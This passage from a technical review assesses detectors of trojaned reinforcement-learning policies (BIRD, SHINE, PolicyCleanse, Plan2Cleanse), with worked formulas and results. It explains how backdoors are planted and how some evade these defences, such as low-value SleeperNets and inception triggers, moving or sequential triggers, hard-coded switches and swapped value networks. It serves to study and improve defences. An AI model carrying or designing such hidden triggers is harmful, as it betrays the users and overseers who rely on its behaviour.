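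On You-Shall-Not-Pass, judging the restored triggers by size gave an F1 of 0.263, compared with 0.667 for BIRD, which judges them by lost return. Flagging every policy would also score 0.667, so the comparison in this game shows that size is a poor measure but doesn't show that lost return is a good one. The 0.263, and the 0.347 that size scored on COMA, may be averages over several tests, because no single test on five trojaned and five clean policies gives exactly either score. All of BIRD's own scores fit a single test.

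### A threshold of −0.9 for win rates

Chen and colleagues report performance in the SMAC and robot games as a win rate. The next table shows how much each policy's performance fell under the planted trigger. The last column divides that drop by the policy's performance without the trigger. This is a generous choice of η_max because it gives the largest justifiable scores.

| Scenario | Without trigger | With trigger | Relative fall |
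|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 | 8 | 0.97 |
| Space Invaders | 610 | 19 | 0.97 |
| Qbert | 13,488 | 150 | 0.99 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 | 146 | 0.92 |
| SMAC, QMIX team | 74.4% | 6.5% | 0.91 |
| SMAC, COMA team | 93.0% | 1.3% | 0.99 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 52.8% | 16.5% | 0.69 |
| Sumo-Humans | 28.9% | 11.2% | 0.61 |
| Run-To-Goal-Ants | 49.7% | 22.5% | 0.55 |

In the robot games, the win rate falls by 18 to 36 percentage points, much as Wang and colleagues found when they introduced the attack. If win rates run from 0 to 1 and η_max is 1, a policy that starts at 52.8% cannot score below −0.528 even if it loses every game, so it cannot reach the threshold of −0.9. BIRD would then flag nothing, and its F1 on You-Shall-Not-Pass would be 0 instead of 0.667. The QMIX team, which starts at 74.4%, could not reach the threshold either.

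The score must therefore use something else, such as the game's underlying rewards or a smaller η_max. Chen and colleagues do not give the values of η_max in their main text. Even with the generous choice, the planted trigger in the robot games would not be enough, so the restored one would have to do more damage. It could, because the opponent performs the planted trigger only at the start of a game, while BIRD adds its perturbation at every step. But BIRD changes the victim's observation rather than the opponent's actions, and it does not appear to check whether an opponent could produce the changed observation. Some of the damage may come from observations that could never occur in a real game, which would harm clean policies too.

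Anyone using BIRD on a game scored by wins has to choose η_max, and probably a new threshold, without guidance from the published experiments. The relative falls for Seaquest and the QMIX team are only just above 0.9, so BIRD would not flag them if the restored trigger were slightly weaker than the planted one.

### Trojans that leave the value estimate low

When the trigger is present, the agent takes the harmful action if that action has the highest Q-value. An attacker can therefore plant a trojan without raising the agent's value estimates above their levels on clean observations.

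Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a two-action example. One action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other, the attacker's target, ends the episode with no reward. With γ = 0.99, the good action has a value of 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the target action has a value of 0. The table gives the values the agent would learn for the start state when the trigger is present.

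| Attack | Q of target action | Q of good action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99 |
| Fixed reward of +60 for the target action, −60 otherwise | 60 | 39 |
| SleeperNets | 1 | 0 |
| Inception | 100 | 99 |

All three attacks succeed, and the agent's real return drops from 99 to 0. But the value estimate falls from 99 to 60 under the fixed reward and to 1 under SleeperNets, so a search for high estimates would move away from the trigger. With a fixed reward, the estimate rises only if the attacker sets the reward above 99, although any reward above 49.5 is enough to plant the trojan.

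The SleeperNets attack adjusts the altered reward to cancel the value of what comes next. *SleeperNets* (2024) proves that the value of a triggered state then equals the probability that the policy takes the target action, so it can't exceed 1. The trigger would still raise the value estimate, as BIRD assumes, in a game where rewards are rare and clean values are well below 1, but not in a game with plentiful rewards.

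The inception attack keeps every reward within the environment's natural range. It changes the training record so that the agent appears to have taken the target action at moments when it really took a good one, and the agent learns to associate the target action with good outcomes. Rathbun and colleagues derive the value of the target action in a triggered state:

$$Q(\text{triggered } s,\ \text{target}) = \max_a Q(s,a)+\frac{\hat r-L}{\gamma}$$

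Here r̂ is the reward at the previous step and L is the lowest reward the environment can give. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, the trigger adds at most 1.01 to the best clean value. It adds nothing when the previous reward was 0, as is common in many games. A search for changes that raise the value estimate may then miss the trigger and find an ordinary change to the picture that makes the agent's position look slightly better. The attack reached 100% success on four Atari games after tampering with at most 0.3% of training steps.

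There is little direct evidence of how well BIRD works against such attacks. Yu and colleagues repaired policies with BIRD and measured recovery on a scale where 0 is the triggered performance and 1 is the clean performance. Recovery was 0.88 against ordinary attacks and 0.64 against one with bounded rewards. The drop is consistent with BIRD restoring triggers less accurately in that case, but the score measures the whole repair, not detection. Rathbun and colleagues say they demonstrate the shortcomings of a group of defences that includes BIRD, but their experiment tests only a different defence, which filters observations. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026), which plants trojans without altering any rewards, repeats the claim that BIRD is easy to evade and cites the same work.

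Two other attacks also weaken the premise. *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* keeps the altered rewards consistent with the value function to within a small tolerance, and still reports success rates near 100% across 12 Atari games. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) inserts a trojan by editing the weights of an already trained policy, so no altered reward reaches the value network, and reports that the trojan evades BIRD.

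BackdooRL's imitation training also doesn't change the rewards, so among BIRD's experiments, its central premise has the least support in the robot games. This may be one reason for the low score on You-Shall-Not-Pass.

### Small, dense and steady triggers

The two penalties help only if the attacker's trigger is small and solid. The largest patch in the tests, 7×7 pixels, covers 0.7% of an 84×84 frame. A faint watermark that changed every pixel by 0.05 would have an R₁ penalty of 353, about 39 times that of the corner patch. Chen and colleagues leave watermark triggers for future work. For a robot whose observation is a list of positions and velocities, R₂ has no obvious meaning, because neighbouring numbers in the list may be unrelated.

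The state-dependent version of BIRD is meant to handle triggers that move. To test it, Chen and colleagues trained Space Invaders agents with a trigger that changed its shape and location from state to state, but the trigger lowered the average return only from 580 to 510, or to 445 when the trojan had a fixed target action. They argue that BIRD would cope with a stronger version, but a test against such a weak attack could not show this. Yu and colleagues later built a sequential trigger, a patch that appears in the four corners of the frame over four consecutive steps, after which the agent takes the harmful actions. BIRD's recovery rate against it was 0.74, again lower than against ordinary attacks.

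BIRD can also miss delayed harm. *BLAST* (2025) describes an attack on cooperating agents in which the harmful actions begin only after the trigger has appeared. It reports that BIRD fails to detect this attack because there is no unusual drop in reward while the restored trigger is present. That test used a different alarm rule from the original BIRD, based on the largest run of falling rewards seen without the trigger. The original rule adds up the return over whole games, so it could in principle detect late harm. However, BIRD adds its perturbation at every step, so a trojan that waits for the trigger to end would never start.

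### The policy and its value network

Chen and colleagues assume that every policy is close to optimal, but a weaker policy has less return to lose. If η_max is 300, a trojaned policy normally earns 200, and returns are never negative, its score cannot fall below −0.67, so BIRD will never flag it at the default threshold. They advise a more conservative threshold for such policies, presumably one closer to zero, which would also flag more clean policies of the kind that failed on Qbert.

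BIRD also needs a value network, which a buyer may lack unless the agent acts by choosing the action with the highest Q-value. A replacement trained on returns from running the policy in a clean environment would not work. It would learn from the environment's true rewards, without the trigger, and so would contain no trace of the attacker's rewards.

A malicious seller could more simply supply a value network from a clean agent. Comparing its predictions with the returns from games without the trigger would not expose the swap, because both the clean network and the original should predict those returns well. In their supplement, Chen and colleagues discuss extending BIRD to cases where the value network is missing or has been replaced with a benign one, but their main results all assume that the defender has the network that was trained with the policy.

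## Finding the trigger by explaining failed episodes

SHINE (Yuan et al., ICML 2024) does not need a clean environment, and it usually does not need the value network that BIRD relies on. It assumes that the attacker can reach any environment the defender can, and that the trigger has already appeared in some recorded episodes. Since the attacker wants the agent to fail, explaining why it failed in those episodes should reveal the trigger.

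SHINE first ranks the time steps of each episode by how much they affected the result. It then looks for the parts of the observation that caused the agent's actions at the most important steps. This requires recorded episodes and the policy's weights. For the SMAC team trained with COMA, SHINE explains the team's central Q function instead of the policy.

### Which steps decided the game

For the ranking, SHINE borrows a model that Guo, Wu and colleagues introduced in *EDGE* (2021). The model learns to predict an episode's final reward from its states and actions. A recurrent network turns each step t into a short list of numbers h, and a smaller network summarises the whole episode as e. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs to similar inputs, then assigns each step a number f. A function called a kernel, k, measures the similarity. EDGE uses one kernel for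 steps and another for episodes:

$$\text{cov}\big(f^{(i)}_t, f^{(j)}_u\big)=\alpha_1^2\,k_1\big(h^{(i)}_t,h^{(j)}_u\big)+\alpha_2^2\,k_2\big(e^{(i)},e^{(j)}\big)$$

Here i and j are episodes, t and u are steps, and the two α's set how much each kind of similarity counts. On Pong, the episode kernel grouped the games into two clusters, one of wins and one of losses.

The prediction itself is a weighted sum:

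$$y^{(i)}=\sum_t w_t f^{(i)}_t+\text{noise}$$

A large weight w means the prediction depends heavily on that step, so SHINE selects the steps with the largest weights. In games that end in a win or a loss, a similar sum gives the probability of each result.

EDGE's main version uses the same weights for every episode, so if step 150 ranks highest in one game, it ranks highest in all of them. Because a trigger can appear at different times, SHINE uses a variant in which a small network computes each weight from h and e. The supplement to *EDGE* reports that this variant is less stable when the input changes slightly, and slightly less faithful to what decided the game. It suggests more training data as one way to improve stability. The Pong model in that study was trained on 21,500 episodes, while SHINE uses between 200 and 1,000.

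There is good evidence that EDGE finds important steps in Pong. When Guo, Wu and colleagues forced an agent to act at random at the 30 steps that EDGE ranked highest across its winning games, its win rate fell by 65 percentage points. Doing the same at steps chosen by other explanation methods lowered it by 20 to 30 points. On You-Shall-Not-Pass, EDGE's advantage was small (35 points, against 29 to 34). Both tests used the version with fixed weights.

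Other methods could replace EDGE. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AIRS, which estimates how much each state contributed within a single episode. It also describes a network that learns when an agent can act at random without changing the result.

### Which pixels drove the action

The selected steps form a set D of observations s and actions a. SHINE looks for a mask m that keeps as few features of the observation as possible while the policy still chooses the same actions. Each entry of the mask is 1 (keep) with probability θ and 0 (black out) otherwise. The search solves

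$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in D}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s\odot m)\big]-\lambda R(\theta)$$

where R is an elastic net, a penalty that combines the absolute values and the squares of the θ's. The published formula adds the penalty instead of subtracting it, which would favour large masks and is presumably a slip. For robots with continuous actions, SHINE compares the two actions by distance.

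A mask entry that jumps between 0 and 1 gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so SHINE replaces it with a smooth approximation:

$$m_j\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\left[\ln\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j}+\ln\frac{u_j}{1-u_j}\right]\right)$$

Here u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into that range, and τ is the temperature. With θ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.9 gives a mask value of 0.99, and u = 0.1 gives 0.01. Most mask values land near 0 or 1, but they still change smoothly with θ.

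SHINE uses the gradients that BIRD avoids, but it has some protection against finding patterns that fool the network without being the trigger, because its mask can only keep pixels that were already in the recorded frames. However, a frame that is black except for a few pixels is unlike anything the policy was trained on, so the policy's response to it may not explain its response to the full frame.

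### A lost point in Pong

Suppose an attacker has trained a Pong agent to move its paddle up whenever a white 3×3 patch appears in the top left corner. In one episode, the ball heads for the bottom of the screen and the agent follows it down, but the patch keeps appearing, so the agent moves the paddle back up and misses the ball. The defender has a recording of the episode's 60 frames and 60 actions, with a result of −1.

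EDGE, trained on this game and a few hundred others, ranks the frames. Suppose it selects ten, and eight of them contain the patch. In those eight, the policy still moves up when everything except the corner is black. In the other two, the paddle moved down because of the ball, so a mask that explained them would have to keep the ball. But the same mask applies to all ten frames, and the ball is in a different place in each. Keeping every position it occupied would add many pixels to the mask and explain only two more actions. The penalty for those pixels would outweigh the gain, so the mask keeps only the nine corner pixels.

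SHINE then averages the colours of those pixels over the ten frames. If the patch has a brightness of 1 and the background 0.3, the average is 0.86, so the restored patch is in the right place but slightly too faint.

The last step is a size filter, which discards any restored patch that covers more than a set share of the observation, for example 5%. In an 84×84 frame, 5% is 352 pixels, enough for an 18×18 patch. The nine corner pixels pass easily, but so would Pong's ball, so SHINE relies on the shared mask to exclude the ball. The trigger that Yuan and colleagues used on SMAC covers 5% of the observation, so they may have used a looser threshold there.

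For a behavioural trigger, the observation already contains numbers for the opponent's position and movement, and the mask selects among these. SHINE takes a continuous run of L steps from each episode and averages the runs step by step:

$$\bar{s}_l=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} m\odot s^{(i)}_{t_l},\qquad l=1,\dots,L$$

The resulting sequence of average states indicates the trigger actions. The three robot games are an easy test because the trigger in each is standing still. Averaging runs that start a few steps apart therefore still shows a motionless opponent, whereas it would blur a trigger made of varied movements.

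### How closely the restored triggers match

Whatever the exact formula behind it, SHINE's fidelity was high in all seven settings.

| Setting | Planted trigger | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 3×3 patch | 0.998 |
| Breakout | 3×3 patch | 0.997 |
| Space Invaders | 3×3 patch | 0.998 |
| SMAC | 5% of the observation | 0.936 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | standing still | 0.930 |
| Sumo-Humans | standing still | 0.973 |
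| Run-To-Goal-Ants | standing still | 0.981 |

Yuan and colleagues also varied the Pong trigger, using a square, a cross and an equals sign, each in four sizes. Fidelity was 0.993 or higher for all three shapes at 3×3 and between 0.959 and 0.972 at 6×6. These differences seem to matter little for the later repair. With the square, a 4×4 trigger restored with a fidelity of 0.998 led to a score of 0.55 after retraining, and a 5×5 trigger restored with a fidelity of 0.976 led to 0.82.

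Ranking the time steps makes a large difference. When the team skipped the ranking and fitted the mask to every recorded frame, the retrained Pong agent scored 0.11 in games with the trigger, compared with 0.73 for the full method and −0.01 for the original agent.

SHINE needs few recordings. Its fidelity on Pong was 0.998 with 100 failed games and 900 successful ones, 0.991 with 50 and 450, and 0.978 with 20 and 180.

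It is less clear how rare the trigger can be. Yuan and colleagues call a trigger that appears with probability 0.1 very infrequent. They report that scores after retraining hardly changed at that level, but do not give the fidelity. Because 0.1 is the probability at each time step, a 60-step game has a 99.8% chance of containing the trigger at least once. Defending against an attacker who shows the trigger in one game out of 200 is a very different problem.

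### Failures with ordinary causes

SHINE explains every loss it is given, whether or not the trigger caused it. In the published Pong tests, the trigger probably played no part in many of the losses. To match SHINE's results, Chen and colleagues ended each Pong episode in *Plan2Cleanse* after the first point. If SHINE's scores also come from single points, its trojaned agent lost about 16% of them without the trigger and 50% with it, so roughly a third of the losses with the trigger would have happened anyway.

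Losses made up 10% of each of the three sets of recordings, but this agent would lose more often than that even without a trigger. The team must have picked the proportions or used a different setup, so the figure of 20 failed games is hard to apply to a defender who has to use whatever losses occur.

Yuan and colleagues reply that the penalty on the mask will leave only the trigger. That is plausible when a good share of the selected frames contain the trigger, as in the example above. But if only one game in 200 contained it and the agent lost every such game, the defender would need about 4,000 games to collect 20 triggered losses. At the same 16% rate, those games would also include roughly 640 ordinary losses. Only 3% of the failures would involve the trigger, and a mask that explained the other 97% would score better.

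Another difficulty is that the trigger may appear well before the failure it causes. In a lost Pong game without a trojan, EDGE highlights the last few steps, when the agent misses the ball. If a trigger early in the game puts the agent out of position, those last frames may not contain it. The problem is worse for policies with memory, such as those in BackdooRL, which keep failing after the trigger has ended. A mask over the current observation cannot reveal a trigger that remains only in the policy's memory. EDGE's high fidelity in the robot games suggests that it did select steps containing the trigger, but the operating environment in these experiments could present the trigger at any step, which makes such steps easier to find.

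SHINE also doesn't determine whether a policy is trojaned. It may produce a small patch even when given a clean agent and its ordinary losses. Yuan and colleagues advise applying it to any agent without first checking for a trojan, and they found that clean agents performed about as well after the full procedure as before. A false trigger therefore seems to do little harm in the repair, but a buyer can learn little from it about whether the seller planted a trojan.

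### Acting after the damage

SHINE needs failed episodes to explain, so it cannot prevent the first failures. Yuan and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable if attackers can reach every environment, and that the aim is to respond quickly and prevent further damage. They acknowledge that even one attack could be very damaging in extremely critical applications. Finding the trigger took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and retraining took another 5. A self-driving car would presumably have to stay off the road for that time, plus however long it took someone to suspect an attack.

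### Triggers that evade the explanation

A trigger that moves around the screen would defeat the shared mask for the same reason the ball does. Yuan and colleagues tried to plant one in Pong but could reduce the agent's score by only 30% with a fixed target action and by 1% with random actions. They took this as a sign that such attacks are hard. Yu and colleagues later built a four-corner trigger, which shows that at least some moving triggers are possible.

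The proposed remedy is to fit a separate mask to each selected frame, using copies of the frame with added noise, and then look for a pattern the masks have in common. Yuan and colleagues do not report testing this. This approach may also lose the main advantage of the shared mask, since the ball is also a small pattern that recurs in different places.

An attacker could also try to corrupt the explanation. The team found only one such attack, which works on methods that use gradients to score each input, and they argue that it does not transfer directly to either stage of SHINE. An attacker would have to design a new one that works alongside the trojan. The team leaves this to future work, so their argument gives little evidence of how hard that would be.

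The mask also has a simpler weakness with black triggers. A black pixel has the value 0 whether or not the mask keeps it, so the penalty should remove it from the mask. The team tested an all-black trigger in Pong and reported a score of 0.725 after retraining, about the usual level. They maintain that the explanation still finds the trigger. Under the published formula, it could do so only if black pixels had a nonzero value or the mask filled hidden pixels with another colour.

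### Attempts to reproduce the results

Chen and colleagues failed to reproduce SHINE's performance for their *Plan2Cleanse* comparison, even after matching the trigger frequencies (0.25 in Pong and 0.2 in Breakout) and tuning the settings. They left SHINE out of their results, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. It is also unclear whether the problem was in finding the trigger or in the retraining.

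Their setup differed from the SHINE study's. Their agents carried trojans from the SleeperNets attack, whereas SHINE's Atari tests used TrojDRL. Without the trigger, their trojaned Pong agent won every point, compared with about 84% for SHINE's. They also cut Breakout games off at 550 steps instead of 2,000. Still, a method meant for unknown trojans should work despite such changes. Yuan and colleagues do not appear to have published a response.

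Other results, however, favor SHINE. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark scores, ranks it first in its tables for *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning (SARL) on Breakout Poisoned* (2026) and *Single-agent Reinforcement Learning (SARL) on SpaceInvaders Poisoned* (2026). SHINE scores 570.9 on Breakout, against 33.1 for the undefended agent, and 951.5 on SpaceInvaders, against 114.1. The scores seem to come from Yu and colleagues' tests of BehaviorGuard, which ranks below SHINE in both tables. They differ from those in the SHINE paper, so they are probably new runs, and researchers have little reason to inflate a rival method's scores. These scores measure the agent after retraining. Neither they nor the failed reproduction independently check the fidelity figures, which still come only from the original study.

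## Searching for opponent behaviour that makes an agent collapse

SHINE can only explain failures that have already happened. When the trigger is a sequence of an opponent's moves, a defender with a simulator can search for it without waiting for a failure, by controlling the opponent and trying different moves to see whether any make the agent collapse. PolicyCleanse (Guo et al., ICCV 2023) trains an opponent to find such moves. Plan2Cleanse (Chen et al.) looks for them by planning ahead, much as a chess program does. PolicyCleanse then uses the triggers it finds to retrain the agent, while Plan2Cleanse uses them to replace the agent's actions during play.

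Losing to an opponent is weak evidence of a trojan on its own, because any agent can lose to a good opponent. PolicyCleanse therefore looks for an agent that keeps failing after its opponent stops playing. In preliminary tests, Guo and colleagues found that robots following the failing part of a trojaned policy did worse than clean robots even when the opponent stood still or moved at random.

### Acting, then standing still

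The PolicyCleanse opponent starts as an untrained network and plays the suspect agent over and over. In each episode it acts for N steps, then stands still for M = 50 steps while the defender adds up the agent's rewards. N is 10 for humanoids and 40 for ants. The opponent learns by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the objective

$$\max_{\theta}\ \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}-\gamma^{t}R_T^{(t)}+\gamma^{N}R_S$$

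Here R_T is the suspect agent's reward at each step, so the opponent gains whatever the agent loses. R_S is a bonus or penalty that depends on what happens while the opponent stands still:

$$R_{\text{sum}}=-\sum_{t=N}^{N+M}R_T^{(t)},\qquad R_S=\begin{cases}+1000 & \text{if } R_{\text{sum}}\ge T\\ -1000 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For ants, T is a threshold on the negated return, whereas for humanoids the opponent earns the bonus if the agent falls over. The criteria probably differ because humanoids fail faster than ants. For BackdooRL, Wang and colleagues trained robots to lose as fast as possible. The humanoids took 40 to 63 steps on average, depending on the game, and the ants took 223, so few ants would have lost by the end of a 50-step wait.

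Watching for a fall also avoids a problem with counting losses, which is that a trigger can reduce them by causing ties. In Run-To-Goal, each robot has to reach the finish line behind the other. According to Wang and colleagues' results table, the trigger cut the humanoid's loss rate in this game from 52% to 21%, because 69% of triggered games ended in a tie. This contradicts the study's text, which describes a general rise in losses.

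Wang and colleagues observe that a motionless ant in Run-To-Goal blocks the other ant's path and delays it by many steps. An opponent with 40 steps to move could learn to stop in front of the agent, which would lower a clean agent's return too.

Standing still can also be the trigger, as it was in the original BackdooRL agents. The second phase would then set off the trojan regardless of what the opponent had done before. That would make a trojaned humanoid very easy to catch, but it could hide a trojaned ant. T comes from runs against a motionless opponent, so the ant's collapse would look normal. Guo and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each trojaned agent a different, randomly chosen trigger.

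### Setting the threshold for ants

To find T, the defender runs the agent 500 times against an opponent that never moves and records the negated return each time. The threshold uses the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse. If MAD is the median distance from the median, the anomaly index of a new result is

$$A=\frac{R_{\text{sum}}-\text{median}}{1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}}$$

Guo and colleagues require an index of at least 4. Solving A = 4 for the negated return gives

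$$T=\text{median}+4\cdot1.4826\cdot\text{MAD}$$

Suppose the defender makes only nine runs, in which the agent earns 60, 56, 54, 52, 50, 49, 47, 44 and 20. With the signs reversed, the median is −50. The runs' distances from the median are 10, 6, 4, 2, 0, 1, 3, 6 and 30, and the median of these distances is 4. T is therefore −50 + 4 × 1.4826 × 4, or about −26.3. A sequence of moves counts as a trigger if the agent earns 26.3 or less after it.

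The run that earned 20 would itself count as triggered, but it has little effect on the threshold because the threshold is based on medians. With the mean and standard deviation instead, T would be about −4, and the agent would have to lose nearly all of its return to count as triggered.

If the returns followed a normal distribution, about one ordinary episode in 32,000 would cross the threshold by chance. In a search that runs 1,000 episodes, the chance of at least one false trigger would be about 3%, and higher if low returns are more common than a normal distribution predicts.

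### Success per seed and per agent

A seed is a number that fixes the simulator's random choices, such as the robots' starting positions. A trojan may be easier to set off in some games than others, so Guo and colleagues train a separate opponent for each seed. Their trigger detection success rate is the share of seeds on which the search finds a trigger. They judge an agent trojaned if the search succeeds on at least one seed.

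The evaluation covered 50 trojaned and 50 clean agents in each of four settings, namely Run-To-Goal with ants, Run-To-Goal with humanoids, You-Shall-Not-Pass, and Sumo. Over 500 seeds, the search's success rate within 2,000 training iterations was at least 11.6% for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. It found no triggers for clean agents.

A low rate per seed can still give a high rate per agent. If each seed succeeds with probability p, and the seeds are independent, the chance that at least one of K seeds succeeds is

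$$1-(1-p)^K$$

| Success per seed | 3 seeds | 10 seeds | 38 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% | 30.9% | 70.9% | 99.1% |
| 36.6% | 74.5% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In three of the four games, Guo and colleagues detected about 80% of the trojaned agents with one seed and all of them with three. These results fit the last row of the table, so the rates of 11.6% and 36.6% are probably for the hardest trojans. Some of the tested trojans make the agent stand still or act at random instead of failing quickly, and these were harder to find because they caused fewer failures.

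The formula also assumes that every trojaned agent is equally easy to catch. An average of 11.6% could instead mean that the rate is 23.2% for half of the agents and 0% for the rest, in which case no number of seeds would detect more than half of them. However, the search found a trigger in every trojaned agent that Guo and colleagues tested.

The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of seeds in the same way. If a clean agent had a 0.1% chance of a false trigger on each seed, it would have a 3.7% chance over 38 seeds. None of the 50 clean agents raised a false alarm, which is encouraging, but with so few agents the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

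Running the search for 2,500 iterations takes about six hours on one graphics card, but Guo and colleagues say it generally finds a first trigger within 1,000 iterations, or about two and a half hours. If the six hours cover a single seed, running 38 seeds one after another would take more than nine days, though the seeds can run in parallel.

### Planning the opponent's moves

Plan2Cleanse does not train an opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves by simulating them and spends more effort on the promising branches. The tree contains only the opponent's moves, because the suspect agent responds to each one as it normally would. The search repeats four steps:

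1. Start from the current state of the game and follow the tree to a state where it can add a new move.
2. Choose the new move. With probability ω, draw it at random from all possible moves. Otherwise, draw it from the region around the best move tried so far in that state.
3. Simulate the move and the agent's response, record the agent's negated reward, then play on to a depth of T steps to estimate what follows. (This T is a number of steps, unlike the threshold above.)
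4. Use the result to update the scores of the moves that led there.

The region in step 2 is a Voronoi cell, which contains every move that is closer to a given tried move than to any other tried move. Suppose a move is a single number between −1 and 1, and the search has tried −0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. If 0.2 scored best, its cell runs from −0.2 to 0.5, halfway to each neighbour. If the search then draws 0.4 from that cell and it scores better, the new best cell runs only from 0.3 to 0.6. The cells shrink around good moves, while the random draws keep testing the rest of the range. The same rule applies to a humanoid's move, which has 17 numbers.

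In step 4, each move receives its own negated reward plus the best score among the moves that follow it:

$$\hat{Q}(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow r_t^{(-)}+\gamma\max_{a_{t+1}}\hat{Q}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

Many versions of tree search score a move by averaging the results of its continuations. Suppose one opening move has four continuations in which the agent loses 0, 0, 0 and 40 points, while another has four in which it loses 15 each. The average favours the second move (15 against 10), but the maximum favours the first. The maximum suits a search for triggers because a single working continuation is enough. However, it also preserves lucky results, so Chen and colleagues replay the best sequences to check that they work reliably.

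The search looks 10 steps ahead for humanoids and 60 for ants. It accepts a trigger for a humanoid if the agent falls. For an ant, the negated return must exceed the same kind of threshold as in PolicyCleanse, calculated from 500 random sequences of moves. The published algorithm has no period when the opponent stands still, so some of the lost return could come from the opponent blocking or shoving the agent, at least in the 60-step ant games.

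### How the two searches compare

Chen and colleagues trained ten trojaned policies for each environment and ran each method on 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. Besides the robots, they used a simulated mobile phone network. Its trojaned controller assigns phones to base stations and sets their power. A malicious phone triggers the trojan by sending a particular sequence of signal measurements. A trigger counts if it disrupts the connection of another phone whose signal had been stable. The network trojans fall into three groups by how readily they respond to their triggers.

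| Setting | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-To-Goal, ants | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Run-To-Goal, humanoids | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Network, often responds | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, sometimes responds | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network, rarely responds | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

On ants, training an opponent with PolicyCleanse for up to 1,000 episodes worked hardly better than making random moves. Chen and colleagues suggest that an ant's limited range of motion makes accidental triggers likely. The episode limit probably also reduced PolicyCleanse's performance. Chen and colleagues note that the original study reached about 80% on humanoids with 3,000 episodes.

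For the trojans that rarely respond, the formula for repeated seeds implies that Plan2Cleanse needs 4 seeds for a 99% chance of detection and PolicyCleanse needs 36. But PolicyCleanse's detection rate per seed, 0.121, has a standard deviation of 0.133. If that spread reflects differences between policies, some must have rates well below the average. For a policy with a rate of 0.01, 36 seeds would give only a 30% chance of detection.

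Plan2Cleanse also needed fewer simulated steps per trigger: 46 versus 765 for humanoids, and 384 versus 1,296 for ants. The humanoid figure is surprisingly low, because 46 steps allow fewer than five attempts at 10 steps each, while random play finds a humanoid trigger only about once in 33,000 episodes. Since the tree search also begins with random moves, its first trigger probably takes many more than 46 steps. The average may include many later triggers that are slight variations on the first.

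The search does not seem to need detailed rewards. When Chen and colleagues replaced them with a single +1 for a win or −1 for a loss at the end of the game, the success rate stayed close to 1 for both kinds of robot. Adding random noise to the rewards also made little difference.

### Patches in Atari frames

For a patch trigger in an Atari game, Plan2Cleanse reduces the search to a single step. It divides the frame into a 7×7 grid and paints over one cell at a time, using the surrounding colours. If the agent's action changes for exactly one of the cells, that cell receives a vote. The method needs frames that already contain the trigger, so, as with SHINE, the defender has to wait for the trigger to appear.

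Chen and colleagues tested four 4×4 triggers on 1,000 frames each, with the trigger in about a tenth of the frames. The correct cell received 44 of 62 votes for an equals sign, 35 of 50 for a cross, 60 of 64 for a checkerboard and 14 of 15 for a square. With a clean agent, the leading cell received 9 of 18 votes. They dismiss that result because 9 votes are not a majority and are less than 1% of the frames. The margin on the second measure is thin, since the square's 14 votes are only 1.4% of the frames. Their stated rule for accepting a trigger is only that one cell leads the vote, and the clean agent probably met it too.

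### Whether a near miss lowers the return

Both searches rely on a partial trigger lowering the agent's return, which seems to happen with the trojans in these tests. The planted triggers in the PolicyCleanse study last 25 steps by default. The humanoid's opponent acts for only 10 steps, too few to perform the full trigger, yet the agents still collapse.

The victim in the BackdooRL experiments may also have responded more strongly as it saw more of the trigger. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, it won about 50% of its games without a trigger, 28% after a 5-step trigger, 20% after a 10-step trigger and none after a 30-step trigger. But Wang and colleagues may have trained a new network for each trigger length, in which case these figures don't show how a network responds to part of its trigger.

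A trojan that responds only to the exact sequence should be much harder to find. In *PolicyGuard*, Guo and Huang (2026) report that PolicyCleanse does no better than guessing on attacks they call hard-coded, with an AUC near 0.5. Guo was also the first author of PolicyCleanse, so this is not just a rival team's assessment. However, they tested it on flagging individual steps during play, which PolicyCleanse was not designed to do.

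In BackdooRL, "hard-coded" refers to a program with an explicit switch between a winning and a failing policy. If Guo and Huang mean the same thing, a nearly correct sequence would have no effect, so the search would have no signal to guide it. A buyer who can inspect the program would notice such a switch, unlike a customer who can only query the agent over a network.

### Clean agents that fall over

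Clean agents can also collapse when an opponent behaves strangely. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents against ordinary humanoids that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents. In the game You-Shall-Not-Pass, the trained opponent never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and it won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. It could make the other robot fall without touching it, and PolicyCleanse looks for a fall as the sign of a trojan in humanoids.

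To find out why the victim lost, Gleave and colleagues hid the opponent's position from it. The victim then won 99% of its games against the same opponent. It had therefore lost because of what it saw, not because of physical contact. This test would not distinguish the weakness from a trojan, because hiding the opponent would also hide a behavioural trigger.

Guo and colleagues reply that their search found no triggers in any clean agent, and that most of the triggers it found in trojaned agents resemble the planted ones more than normal play. Chen and colleagues make a similar argument with measurements. For humanoids, found triggers were an average distance of 2.5 from the planted trigger, while normal play was 3.7 from it. For ants, the distances were 1.9 and 2.4. The found triggers are somewhat closer to the planted ones than normal play is, but far from exact copies. A better comparison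 would use sequences that defeat a clean agent, since those may also be closer to a planted trigger than normal play is.

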